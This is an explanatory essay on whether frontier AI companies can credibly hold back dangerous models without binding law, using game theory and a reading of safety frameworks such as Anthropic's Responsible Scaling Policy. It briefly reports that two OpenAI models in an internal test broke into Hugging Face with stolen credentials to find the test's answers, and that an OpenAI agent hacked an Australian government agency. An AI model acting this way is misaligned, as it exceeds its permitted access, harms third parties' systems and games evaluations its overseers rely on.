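# Restraint of dangerous AI by private companies without treaties or statutes

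## What private companies hold and what does not bind them

A few private companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of their models can do serious harm. In most cases the company alone decides whether to train such a model, what to use it for, and whether to release it and to whom. A company exercises restraint when it could go ahead but chooses not to. Governments have so far required very little restraint by law, so a hospital or bank that benefits from it depends on a decision the company can change.

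### Dangerous capabilities and why companies have them

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. Lawmakers have chosen different definitions of that scale. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Several other American states have adopted the same death count, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The European Union also counts disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights.

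Large software systems contain flaws that their makers have not yet found, known as zero-days, and an attacker who finds one first can use it in a cyberattack before any repair exists. Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders want the same skill, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

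Biological misuse is harder to judge. A model can write laboratory instructions, troubleshoot a failed procedure and answer technical questions, so it might help a person with little training do work that used to need an expert. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The real-world risk remains substantially uncertain because of the practical obstacles to making a weapon, according to Inside Privacy's digest of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

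In a 2025 laboratory study, language models gave novices no clear advantage. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. The study's result is less reassuring now, because part of the protection came from the models' mistakes, and 2026 models make fewer of them.

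In both fields, the harmful skill comes with the useful one. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. This is largely why companies hold these capabilities and states mostly do not. The companies were trying to build better programmers and research assistants, which have an enormous market.

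Cost is the main remaining reason that private companies hold the leading models. Bengio and colleagues report that these models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and CSIS finds that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability to stay at the frontier. States have other strengths, including classified intelligence about attackers and some control over the supply of advanced chips, but they have come to rely on the firms for the models themselves. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, meant to strengthen the country against biological threats, relies on up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

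### Five points at which a company can hold back

A company can first exercise restraint at training, by declining to build a model or by building it more slowly. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, backed the idea but did not help work out the details. A company that has trained a dangerous model can still delete it, though its staff will remember how they made it.

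Outsiders tend to forget about internal use, but a finished model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of hacking skill on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The models accessed the internet and used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the test's answers (Hindustan Times, *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*). A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot undo what the model has already done to other people's machines.

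The third point is release to the public, and keeping a finished model from the public is called withholding. Most released models stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests to them. The company can therefore tighten the safeguards for everyone at once or withdraw the model altogether, but users keep whatever they have already made with it.

A company can also restrict access to a model by giving it only to selected people or organisations, such as vetted defenders of computer systems, and can cut off any of them later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run programmes that vet users for advanced capabilities, The Irish Times reports. Unauthorised users may still get in, though. Just Security mentions reports that some had got into Mythos and other Anthropic models within weeks of the restricted launch.

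The last point is publication of the weights, the trained parameters that a model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Hosting sites can take their copies down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated people will find copies elsewhere and that the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Theft would have much the same effect without any decision by the company. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

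Of the five, only publication is irreversible by its nature. At the other four, a company can change course and stop further harm from its own copy, provided nobody has stolen it. A company can also abandon restraint at any of the five, even a day after holding back.

Restraint also becomes less effective over time, whatever the company does. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested two recent open-weight models on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute is now also measuring whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biology models from published descriptions, work it describes in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Some developers of these models publish only a partial description,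 partly to limit misuse. If a coding agent can rebuild the model from that description, withholding the original achieves less.

### Practices, promises and law

People use the word "commitment" for several different things. The weakest is unilateral practice, which is what one company does, whether or not it ever said it would. For outsiders, Anthropic's decision on Mythos was of this kind, since no regulator could have demanded it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct and may withdraw. The most elaborate of these are safety frameworks, written policies that set out which safeguards each capability requires and when the company will stop. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

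A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, upheld by approval and disapproval. It can be unwritten, but it exists only if other developers, employees, customers and governments would think worse of a company for departing from it. One company's habit, however admirable, is therefore not yet a norm.

Soft law consists of codes, pledges and standards that guide conduct but create no enforceable duty of their own. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess safety. The accord's text is soft law, and signing it is a voluntary commitment. A binding instrument is a treaty, statute or regulation that creates a legal duty whether or not the company agrees.

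As of December 2026, no treaty limits the dangerous capabilities of AI models. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, only bills and drafts that lack consensus, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). California and the European Union impose some duties, chiefly to assess risks, document safeguards and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The federal government has also used an older power, export control, at least once. According to CSIS, a June 2026 directive blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models.

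A treaty does not look close. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026), and Amodei has suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). But when the American and Chinese presidents met in the same month, their governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents and reached no agreement on slowing development. Trump had just told the UN that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #82*). Talks on a narrower subject, weapons that select and attack targets without human control, are in their fourteenth year, and in November countries agreed to extend them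 for two more years (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

### Inspectors without authority over AI companies

For chemical weapons, an expert body with legal powers already exists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has 193 member states and sends inspectors to verify that they comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in March 2026, one of the OPCW's expert groups concluded that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. The group cited an experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and got tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical weapons.

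The group saw that vendors of such software could verify who their users are, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test models for dangerous uses before deployment. But on vendors, it recommended only that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of them, try to make them aware of the risks and promote good governance.

It could hardly have asked for more, because the Convention puts its obligations on states. As Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its test results for outside review or consult the inspectorate before deploying a new model. Companies also hold evidence that national authorities would need. The OPCW group would like those authorities to look for warning signs of misuse such as unusual patterns of queries on chemical design platforms, but the queries are recorded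 in the vendors' own logs. Traditional monitoring relies on records of who bought which chemicals and equipment, and those records provide only partial evidence once a user can design a molecule with AI and have a remote laboratory make it.

Companies are hiring their own specialists. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, with at least five years' experience in the field, and OpenAI reportedly sought someone similar for biological and chemical risks. Sofi compares these employees to the verification officers of international bodies. Unlike an OPCW inspector, however, they check their own employer's conduct, and the employer can overrule them.

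### Three questions and four tests

Arguments about company restraint often conflate three questions: whether the company is holding back now, whether it will continue when that becomes expensive, and whether others will do the same.

The answers to these questions can differ within a single company over a few months. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety framework a promise to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures. Sofi quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Two months later the company withheld Mythos. It was still exercising restraint, but it no longer promised to do so whatever its rivals did. Its answer to the third question, about rivals, had determined its answer to the second, about commitment.

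Four tests help show whether a company's restraint is likely to last. One is whether the restraint continues when it becomes more expensive. Holding back a model costs little when the model would have earned little, or when no competitor has anything like it. A record of restraint under those conditions is weak evidence of what the company will do once a rival is selling the same capability.

Restraint also depends on who leads a company. A Just Security article raises the possibility that the next model like Mythos will come from a lab whose leaders see the same capabilities and prefer to deploy them widely and fast. A company that now holds back could do the same under a new chief executive. New leaders can reverse government measures too. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required companies to report on their largest training runs.

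A restraint passes the test of coverage if it applies to those who never agreed to it. A promise covers at most the company that made it. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Coverage matters most for open weights, because one developer can undo everyone else's restraint by publishing a capability they withheld.

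Finally, others can respond to a breach only if they can see it, and the five points of restraint differ greatly in how visible a breach would be. Anyone can see when a company publishes weights. A training run or an internal test may leave no trace outside the building, and even when something escapes, the public may learn of it late. According to the Center for AI Safety, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government agency in June 2026, and the public heard of it in September, when the prime minister announced it during the UN General Assembly.

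## Working out whether holding back pays

A company that holds back gives up sales, and perhaps its place at the front of the field, in exchange for a lower risk of disaster. Whether this is worthwhile depends a great deal on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a way to work this out, but it needs an assumption about what companies want. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assume that companies want only profit. They find this implausible, since the people who run and fund companies also care about avoiding harm, but they use it as a worst case because if restraint makes sense for a company that wants only profit, it should also make sense for a more scrupulous one.

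### Two developers, two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs T, R, P and S. In this example, a developer earns T = 5 if it races while its rival holds back, R = 3 if both hold back, P = 1 if both race, and S = 0 if it holds back alone. The payoffs can be in any unit of profit.

If the rival holds back, the company earns 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company earns 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing earns more either way. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and earn 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it underlies the usual claim that any AI company that slows down will lose out.

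Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that hurts both companies, whoever is at fault. For instance, a model might cripple a national payment system, and governments might then shut down the whole industry. If the expected loss to each company is 3 whenever at least one of them races, each company's result falls by 3 in every case except joint restraint.

| The company's choice | Prisoner's dilemma: rival restrains | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Shared disaster: rival restrains | Shared disaster: rival races |
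|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Racing alone now brings 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint. But if the rival races, the danger exists regardless, and the company loses less by racing too. Each company therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

In an assurance game, a company has to judge how far it can trust its rival. Askell and colleagues use the rule that a company should hold back when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. Here p is the chance that the rival will hold back, and the company's payoff is R if both hold back, S if only the company does, T if only the rival does, and P if neither does. With the shared-disaster payoffs, the company should hold back whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough. Askell and colleagues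 use the same rule to identify five conditions that favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from restraining together, a smaller loss from restraining alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse result when everyone races.

People disagree about which model from game theory fits AI companies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as how racers see their own situation and rejects that view, arguing that racing raises the risks to the racer, may bring smaller benefits than expected, and makes opponents more likely to race.

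Disagreement about the expected harm from a disaster can itself start a race. An executive who estimates that harm at 1 still gets 4 by racing alone, compared with 3 from joint restraint, and so will race. A more cautious rival who expects this does better by racing too.

In other industries, outside pressures have changed the payoff from restraint. Drug companies also profit from being early, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and customers deter them from cutting safety to a minimum by making them pay for much more of the harm they cause. These pressures were weaker for AI companies when the paper was written, and the binding rules in force in 2026 mostly concern assessment and reporting.

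The numbers in the table are invented, but a much fuller model gives similar results. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced of the two firms' models gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk generally grows as the gap widens. When the risk is low enough, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm gains by leaving. When the risk is high, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. In between, both are equilibria.

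The middle range is troubling because a company cannot get out of a race there by setting a good example. In one worked case, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it had kept racing. The loss is only 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race, even though both firms would be better off if both paced. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms all favour pacing. Higher risk has this effect in their model because both firms know how high the risk is, which no one can say of the real companies.

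### How long a breach can go unnoticed

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma can still restrain each other if they face the same choice month after month. Each can hold back for as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if it discovers a breach, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Whether the threat works depends on how much a company can gain from a breach before the other notices.

Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit due next month, and let k be the number of months before the rival discovers a breach. A company that holds back forever earns R every month, which is worth

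R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A company that breaches earns T for k months and P in every month after that, which is worth

T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + d^k P / (1 − d).

Restraint pays at least as well as a breach if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), and so

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the breacher's monthly gain before detection. The denominator is its monthly loss once the rival retaliates, compared with undetected cheating. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. At d = 0.95, d^k stays above 0.5 for 13 months, so restraint can survive a detection delay of about that long. If T, the value of racing alone, is 20 instead of 5, the fraction is 17/19, or 0.89, and the tolerable delay shrinks to two months.

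A payoff of 20 could represent a capability that many customers want and nobody else sells. So the same two companies might keep a promise about ordinary models for years but break one about a model like Mythos within a few months. Whether a promise holds also depends on what it covers, because rivals notice a public release the same day, while a secret training run could easily stay hidden for more than two months.

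Patience also makes a large difference. At d = 0.95 a company values a dollar due in a year at 54 cents, which is very impatient by ordinary business standards. At d = 0.99 the tolerable delays rise to 68 months and 11 months. A company that must show investors rapid growth is therefore a worse partner in restraint than one with secure funding, even if its managers are equally sincere.

Fudenberg and Koh treat the same problem as a lag between building a model internally and deploying it, since the rival learns of the model only when it is deployed. When the risk of disaster is low, pacing fails no matter how short the lag is. When the risk is intermediate, pacing lasts only if the lag is no longer than some maximum. When the risk is high, pacing lasts no matter how long the lag is, because each firm fears the disaster enough to hold back even without a threat from its rival.

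Their model also shows a weakness in the simple formula, which assumes that a firm caught breaching falls straight back to P. A firm that races in secret builds a lead, and a rival that can go no faster cannot close it afterwards. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development, a year of secret racing puts the firm six months ahead permanently. The delays calculated above are therefore too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff.

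Even companies that would all like to stop may keep going if they lack good information. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If neither can observe the other properly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

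### A decisive lead, more rivals and a last round

Small changes to the example have large effects on the delay that restraint can survive.

| Situation | Value that d^k must reach | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.95) | 0.50 | 13 months |
| Larger prize (T = 20) | 0.89 | 2 months |
| Breacher still earns 2.5 a month after discovery | 0.80 | 4 months |
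| Breacher still earns 3 a month after discovery | 1.00 | none |
| More companies share the market (R = 2) | 0.75 | 5 months |
| Each month there is a 5 per cent chance that the game ends | 0.50, with d cut to 0.9025 | 6 months |

Retaliation cannot deter a company that would earn at least as much after its breach is discovered as it would by holding back. A decisive lead could allow a company to earn that much. A company that expects a few months of secret work to put it permanently out of its rivals' reach therefore has no reason to fear discovery, even if the expectation is wrong.

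A large existing lead can make it easier for a developer to hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is given a random level of capability and chooses how much safety to apply. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. When every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader far ahead of the second team can take full precautions and still win, but a leader only just ahead takes hardly any.

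A team that is behind is harder to reassure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led people playing such a game to develop AI unsafely. The follower also races in the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, where the leader waits for it to catch up.

More rivals make restraint harder. The condition for restraint has to hold for every company, so the company most tempted to race sets the limit. If four companies would gain 5 by racing alone and a fifth would gain 20, the group can tolerate a delay of only two months. Each company also gains less from joint restraint when more of them share the market. A company that never agreed to anything is a worse problem, because it gets T when the others hold back.

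Armstrong and colleagues get a similar result for the number of teams, and a stronger one for hostility between them. They measure hostility, which they call enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In one case they consider, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and capability can vary by as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. At full hostility, the risk of disaster is then 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. With two teams at half that hostility, the risk is zero. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on precautions, because only weak teams then skimp, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

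Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding is that letting teams know each other's capabilities can raise the risk, from 50 to 67 per cent in the two-team example at full hostility. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about transparency because they model a repeated game, while Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with one prize. In a single race, teams can use information to judge how much safety to sacrifice, but nobody can later punish a team that sacrificed too much. The leading companies of 2026 release model after model, so the repeated game fits them better, provided they expect it to continue.

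If both companies know when their competition will end, restraint breaks down. Nobody can punish a breach committed in the last month, so both race in that month. Since they will race then anyway, a threat about the last month deters nothing in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An uncertain end does less damage, as the table shows. Askell and colleagues thought it speculative that AI development has a finishing line, but warned that very rapid progress could make development more like a game played once. An executive who believes that the next model will settle the contest has little reason to care about a reputation for restraint afterwards. Restraint can still survive a known last round in an assurance game, because each company does better when both hold back than when it races alone.

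### When rivals can believe a promise

A promise to hold back is credible if the company will still want to keep it when the time comes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked whether the United States could credibly promise rival states that it would not use extremely powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if no one else had such AI. The paper is about governments, but much of its reasoning also applies to companies.

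One way to make a promise credible is to arrange a penalty, such as public disgrace, that applies only if the promise is broken. In one model, this works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Money already spent does not help, because a state that intended to break its word would gain even more from being trusted than an honest state would, so it would spend the money too. By the same logic, a company's large safety budget is weak evidence that it will hold back a profitable model.

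Two further problems apply to AI in particular. Patell and Guest call one the power shift, in which a penalty that looks severe today may later look trivial to someone who has gained enormous wealth or power. A company that agreed in 2025 to forfeit $100 million for a breach might consider that a minor expense a few years later. The other is the type shift, in which the people who made the promise leave or change their minds.

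Patell and Guest's more promising ideas include escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable that its owner loses by breaking a promise. For example, a country could keep AI chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the hosts could seize them. Patell and Guest worry that a very powerful state might take its deposit back by force. A company would find it much harder to do that, and it can also sign contracts that a court will enforce. But it would still have to set a deposit large enough to matter later.

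They conclude that credible restraint is very difficult when rivals are sure that the United States will get overwhelming power, and more feasible when rivals are unsure, since partial reassurance may then be enough. Partial reassurance can also be enough in the assurance game. With the payoffs in the earlier table, a company only needs to persuade its rival that it is more likely than not to hold back.

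*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers who choose between safe work and unsafe work that is faster and cheaper. In the model, if unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, it is better for the developers as a group when the chance of a disaster is below about 33 per cent. Above about 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any prompting. Between those figures, the group would do better with safety, but individual developers tend to switch to unsafe work.

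Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety, with a penalty that slows anyone who breaks that commitment. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful strategy is to commit, keep the promise, punish those who break theirs, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit. Refusers escape the penalty, but they do not get a slower rival to exploit. Some developers who break their promise survive when punishing them slows the punisher equally. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

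Some of the model's assumptions are optimistic. Developers spot a breach in the next round, and a disaster takes away the risk-taker's winnings but harms nobody else. When Han and colleagues describe unsafe work as collectively better at low risk, they count only the developers' payoffs and leave out harm to others, such as a hospital that loses its computer systems.

Still, the model gives another way to view Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Dropping the promise weakened Anthropic's commitment, but a company that promises to hold back even if its rivals don't is committing to accept S, the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and rivals may reasonably doubt that it would. A promise to hold back if named rivals do the same requires less sacrifice and is easier to believe, so long as each company can tell whether the others have complied.

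### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can change the payoffs the market sets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but says that Anthropic has tried to get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic's responsible practices are supposed to spread to other companies. When people take jobs at Anthropic because of a practice, the company asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety techniques also spread, because any company can adopt them.

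In the game, staff, customers and press add a bonus to restraint. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of more than 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. If racing alone is worth 20, the bonus must be more than 17. The mechanism should therefore work well for practices that cost little and badly for giving up a very profitable model.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly said that his company would do the same (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). But neither Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan, which also included limits on the pace of development, and the big companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

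Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, says the evaluators have since received less than the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, the rivals were more willing to copy the promise of full access than to provide it.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that, to lead on safety in the way Amodei describes, Anthropic also tries to lead on capability. Its rivals then copy some of its safety practices, but they also speed up. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the modest improvement in care doesn't justify a faster race. He is also a little doubtful of the evidence from recruits, since people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for.

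Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension. He argues in defence that a leader pulls others up more strongly, but allows that a company that is not in front can still do so to some extent. Mowshowitz stresses that concession because it means Anthropic could set an example from second place.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge, so speeding up adds to the danger if a company is in the lead but not if it is in second place. This supports Mowshowitz. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, while Amodei argues that a safety-minded leader makes it advance faster, for its rivals as well as itself. On this view, Anthropic's lead is worth having only if it speeds up safety across the industry more than it speeds up capability.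 Amodei points to his company's record, including occasions when it gave up revenue or much of its lead, but he doesn't measure either effect.

Amodei's own position makes the claim harder to assess. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. Amodei may well be sincere, but a rival deciding whether to follow him has to consider what it would lose, which for the company in second place is the chance to overtake.

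## Reading a company's written safety commitment

To learn what a developer has promised, a reader has to start with its safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. That month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

A clause in a safety commitment constrains a company only if, in some foreseeable case, the company would have to either give up something it wants or admit that it broke its word. Many clauses don't meet this condition, often because of a word or two.

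### The parts of a framework

Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company must add protection. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical when, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

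Most of the thresholds are written as descriptions, so someone has to judge whether a model fits them. xAI uses numerical thresholds but says only that it "may utilize" them, so it could ignore every one without breaking its commitment.

A threshold also needs a good test, because careless testing can miss a model's dangerous abilities. Seven of the twelve companies say they will try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, and nine say when or how often they will test. Anthropic once committed to testing every three months. Anthropic's version history (2026) records that in October 2024 the company admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques out of others, such as letting the model reason step by step. The late round counted as a lapse only because the policy specified an interval. The lapses were small, and the next version of the policy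 allowed six months between rounds.

All twelve companies describe safeguards for the models they release, and eleven describe security for the weights, but few say how good the safeguards must be. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards", and OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI generally gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the document is not much of a commitment.

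For a reader interested in restraint, the most important part of a commitment is the condition for halting. Nine companies say when they would stop a deployment, and eight say when they would stop development. Amazon and xAI are among those that cover deployment but not development, and Cohere covers neither. Meta states fairly plainly that it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

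Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards to match. On 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that OpenAI's model Astra might be Critical for hacking. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first OpenAI had given at that level, and set out stronger safeguards. The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The threshold made a difference, but OpenAI decided what would satisfy it when it already had the model, wanted to release it and was rewriting the framework.

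### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

A company can fully comply with its current framework and still have abandoned an earlier promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example that readers can check, because Anthropic has kept the old versions online.

Anthropic's 2023 policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2, defined ASL-3 as the next level of risk, and wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This commitment included writing the tests that would warn of ASL-4. The promise was sensible, since a company that has not yet built a dangerous model has less reason to write a lenient standard for it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers similarly agree to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached.

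Version 2.0, in October 2024, changed each level (ASL) to refer to a set of safeguards instead of a model. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

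On 14 May, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protection. Anthropic's tests had not ruled out that the model could help novices make biological weapons.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had a rigorous process for changing it. Anthropic later added, correctly, that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the tests were still missing.

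Both sides had a point. Anthropic followed its own procedure in changing the policy, and the full changelog records the decision. But the summary on its version history page mentions only the new promise to reconsider the thresholds, so a reader of that page would not learn that Anthropic had removed an older promise less than two months before it would have had to keep it.

### What version 3.0 gave up

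Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's written safety commitment now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

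Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps some firm commitments. The company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the dangers. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic grades publicly but does not treat as hard commitments.

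The Roadmap's goals can be quite specific. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding more jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) by January 2027 than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, but readers can at least see what the goal was and when it was due.

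Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite. First, it argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, it knew too little about future models to list their controls in advance. It found such lists too rigid and now prefers to say what a developer would have to argue.

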